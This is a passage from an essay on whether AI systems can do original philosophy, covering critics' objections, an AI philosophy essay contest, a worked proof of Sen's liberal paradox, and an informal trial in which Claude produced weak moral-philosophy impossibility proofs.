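Schwitzgebel does think that quality suffers. In Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, he argues that human experts "think differently and better than LLMs", and that their choice of words reflects sensitivities they may not know they have. Someone who only approves a model's text will easily let an imprecise word pass. In philosophy that can ruin an argument, as when "forced" replaces "caused" in a discussion of free will. One reader objected that recent models are rather good at grasping what a person meant but didn't quite manage to say. Another reader,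 whose experience supports Schwitzgebel, sometimes found a passage by Claude hard to follow and, unlike with a human author, had no confidence that it made sense at all.

Dan Kaufman raises a more sweeping objection in Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*. He holds that beauty, value, obligation and virtue all presuppose human feelings and perceptions, which language models lack, and that philosophy is much more like literature than science. If he is right, better technical reasoning won't help with large parts of philosophy. One reply was that his description doesn't fit logic and parts of metaphysics, which are about proving things.

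In another reply, A.B. Jimenez-Cordero argues that much of philosophy is a kind of search. A philosopher takes a claim, tries one type of objection after another until something works, and then looks for a version of the claim that survives. Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to excel at this because the main difficulty is the number of combinations, and compares it to how AI systems try standard techniques on a mathematical problem until one succeeds. But in philosophy someone has to judge whether each objection works, and in August 2026 the best models still scored well below the ceiling on LMCA, which tests that judgment.

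Mapping existing arguments is easier than making new ones. Noichl had GPT-4o extract the positions that each author defended or attacked in 1,025 papers, most of them on the philosophy of AI. He used the 6,059 positions it found to map the field. Even in 2024, the map placed opposing camps sensibly, such as those for and against the claim that a computer could think.

### The AI Philosophy Competition

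Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore have organised a competition for AI-written essays. According to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*, it aims to measure AI's philosophical abilities in a way the profession can see for itself. Entries closed on October 31, 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

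Each entrant could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. AI had to generate most of the text, though the rules allowed some human guidance. Entrants also had to explain in a methodology report how they produced each essay. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne, Herman Cappelen and Cian Dorr, as well as Easwaran and Greco. The three best essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the judges have another $5,000 to award for creative methods.

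If the best essays are excellent, they will show that a person and a model can produce excellent philosophy together, but not that a model can do it alone. An entrant may have suggested the thesis or pointed out the objection that made the essay interesting. Even an entrant who contributes no ideas can help a great deal by selecting the best of the model's essays. Suppose a model writes one good essay in every 50 attempts. An entrant who has it write 100 essays has an 87% chance of getting at least one good one, but must then recognise it, and recognising good philosophy is a large part of philosophical skill. The methodology reports should show roughly how much each entrant did, though entrants write the reports themselves.

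Disappointing essays would be easier to interpret, because if the best entries were poor even with human help, unaided models would probably do no better. Still, prizes of this size may not attract many people willing to spend weeks on an entry, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out after the deadline.

The methods could be more informative than the essays. If the winners mostly found ways around flaws such as repetitiveness, their methods may soon matter less, because AI companies may fix those flaws. A method that made several models better at finding and testing arguments would be more important, because it would suggest that the models have abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out.

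The contest can't test the ranking claim, because entrants chose their own models and methods. To test it, the organisers would need to have many models answer the same questions without human help, mix the models' essays with some by students and professors, and not tell the judges who or what wrote each essay.

### Proofs in moral philosophy

Technical strength should help most where philosophers prove theorems. Many of their best-known theorems are impossibility results like Arrow's, which show that several attractive principles cannot all hold. In 1970, Amartya Sen gave a very short proof that personal liberty can conflict with giving people what they unanimously want.

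Suppose there is one copy of a scandalous novel. Either Ann reads it, Ben reads it, or nobody does. Ann disapproves of the book and would prefer that nobody read it, but she would rather read it herself than let it corrupt Ben. Ben loves the book. He would most like Ann to read it, because he thinks it would broaden her mind, but he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
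|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Nobody reads it | Ann reads it | Ben reads it |
| Ben | Ann reads it | Ben reads it | Nobody reads it |

Sen asked for a rule that ranks the options for society as a whole and meets four conditions:

- **Generality:** the rule works whatever preferences people have.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- **Liberty:** at least two people each have some private choice between two options, and the rule ranks those options as that person does.
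- **No circles:** the rule never ranks A above B, B above C and C above A.

Let Ann's private choice be whether she reads the book or nobody does, and let Ben's be whether he reads it or nobody does. The contradiction takes four steps:

1. Ann prefers nobody reading the book to reading it herself. By liberty, "nobody" ranks above "Ann".
2. Ben prefers reading the book to nobody reading it. By liberty, "Ben" ranks above "nobody".
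3. Both of them prefer Ann reading it to Ben reading it. By unanimity, "Ann" ranks above "Ben".
4. So "Ann" ranks above "Ben", "Ben" above "nobody", and "nobody" above "Ann", which is a circle.

In this example the two private choices share an option, "nobody". The proof also works if they share none. Suppose Ann decides between W and X, and Ben between Y and Z. If Ann prefers W to X, Ben prefers Y to Z, and everyone prefers X to Y and Z to W, the ranking is again circular. Two people can't both have the final say over the same pair of options, since they might disagree. So no rule can meet all four conditions.

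As with Arrow's theorem, the proof doesn't settle which condition to give up. Sen concluded that unanimity should not always prevail. What Ann and Ben each read is arguably none of the other's business, and without their wishes about each other's reading, the conflict disappears. Robert Nozick answered that Ann's right lets her decide whether she reads the book, not how society ranks the outcomes, and that society can rank only the options that people's rights leave open. Choosing between Sen and Nozick requires a view about what rights are.

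Someone has to find conditions that people care about and don't already know to conflict before anyone can prove such a theorem or argue about it. Sen's achievement was mostly to see what to prove, since mathematics undergraduates regularly write harder proofs than his.

Claude was poor at writing original philosophy in one informal trial. A blogger asked it for new impossibility proofs in moral philosophy in three separate sessions, with different guidance each time.

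One of the proofs built on a theorem by Gustaf Arrhenius, who showed in 2000 that every theory about how to compare populations of different sizes has at least one conclusion that most people find hard to accept. Claude argued that people who are unsure which moral theory is true can't escape this by weighing several of them. The blogger found the idea somewhat interesting but obvious, since weighing theories still produces a ranking of populations, and the theorem already applies to any such ranking. A reader also noticed that Claude had introduced an extra condition that its proof never used.

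Another proof was about value systems that try both to maximise welfare and to reduce people's most serious complaints. Its conclusion followed almost entirely from how Claude had defined a complaint, and didn't depend on the part about maximising welfare. The last proof was meant to show that an AI agent can't meet five reasonable requirements at once, but the result was a trivial special case of Sen's theorem.

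Claude's main problem was that it had little idea what was worth proving. Without being asked, it noticed that one proof depended on a definition and that another was a special case of a known result, but it presented them anyway. The agents that wrote AI research papers had a similar weakness, adding caveats when they should have changed their approach.

There were only three attempts, and the blogger didn't say which version of Claude wrote the proofs. But someone else who had used language models for formal philosophy reported similar problems. The models were bad at inventing proofs, following arguments and finding counterexamples, even where the work seemed close to mathematics. This person had expected mathematical skill to carry over better, and suggested that the training text might be the cause, because it contains little bad mathematical reasoning but a huge amount of bad philosophical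 reasoning.

The blogger proposed a better trial, in which many copies of a model write dozens of proofs and another copy throws out those that only restate known results. The trial would be most informative if it used one of the systems that solved open mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026. If such a system still couldn't find conditions worth studying, this would be strong evidence that being good at deriving conclusions doesn't make a system good at choosing what to derive, even in the most mathematical part of ethics.

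### Who can say that a result is good

As of early December 2026, no AI system appears to have produced a philosophical result that experts regard as important. Goldstein's article comes closest, but its thesis was his own. Greco thinks journals should publish important results by AI if they appear, but he hadn't seen any when he wrote in the summer.

A successful paper would be harder to identify in philosophy than in mathematics. Lean can detect faulty proofs before any expert reads them, but philosophers have no equivalent tool. If OpenAI had released 722 philosophy papers in October, and two referees had each spent five hours on every paper, the reviews would have taken about 7,200 hours, or roughly four years for one person working full time.

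The referees would also have disagreed about many of the papers. On LMCA, a few disagreements about short critiques remained large even after hours of discussion, and readers of a full paper have far more to disagree about. Mathematicians can disagree about a theorem's importance too, but they can usually settle quickly whether a Lean proof is valid.

Some philosophers may never read the papers. In the Daily Nous discussion of Schwitzgebel's argument, Patrick Lin defended skipping anything written with AI as a reasonable way to limit one's reading, partly because people who use AI can produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them. This is sensible for a busy reader, but if enough philosophers do it, a good paper by an AI could go unnoticed.
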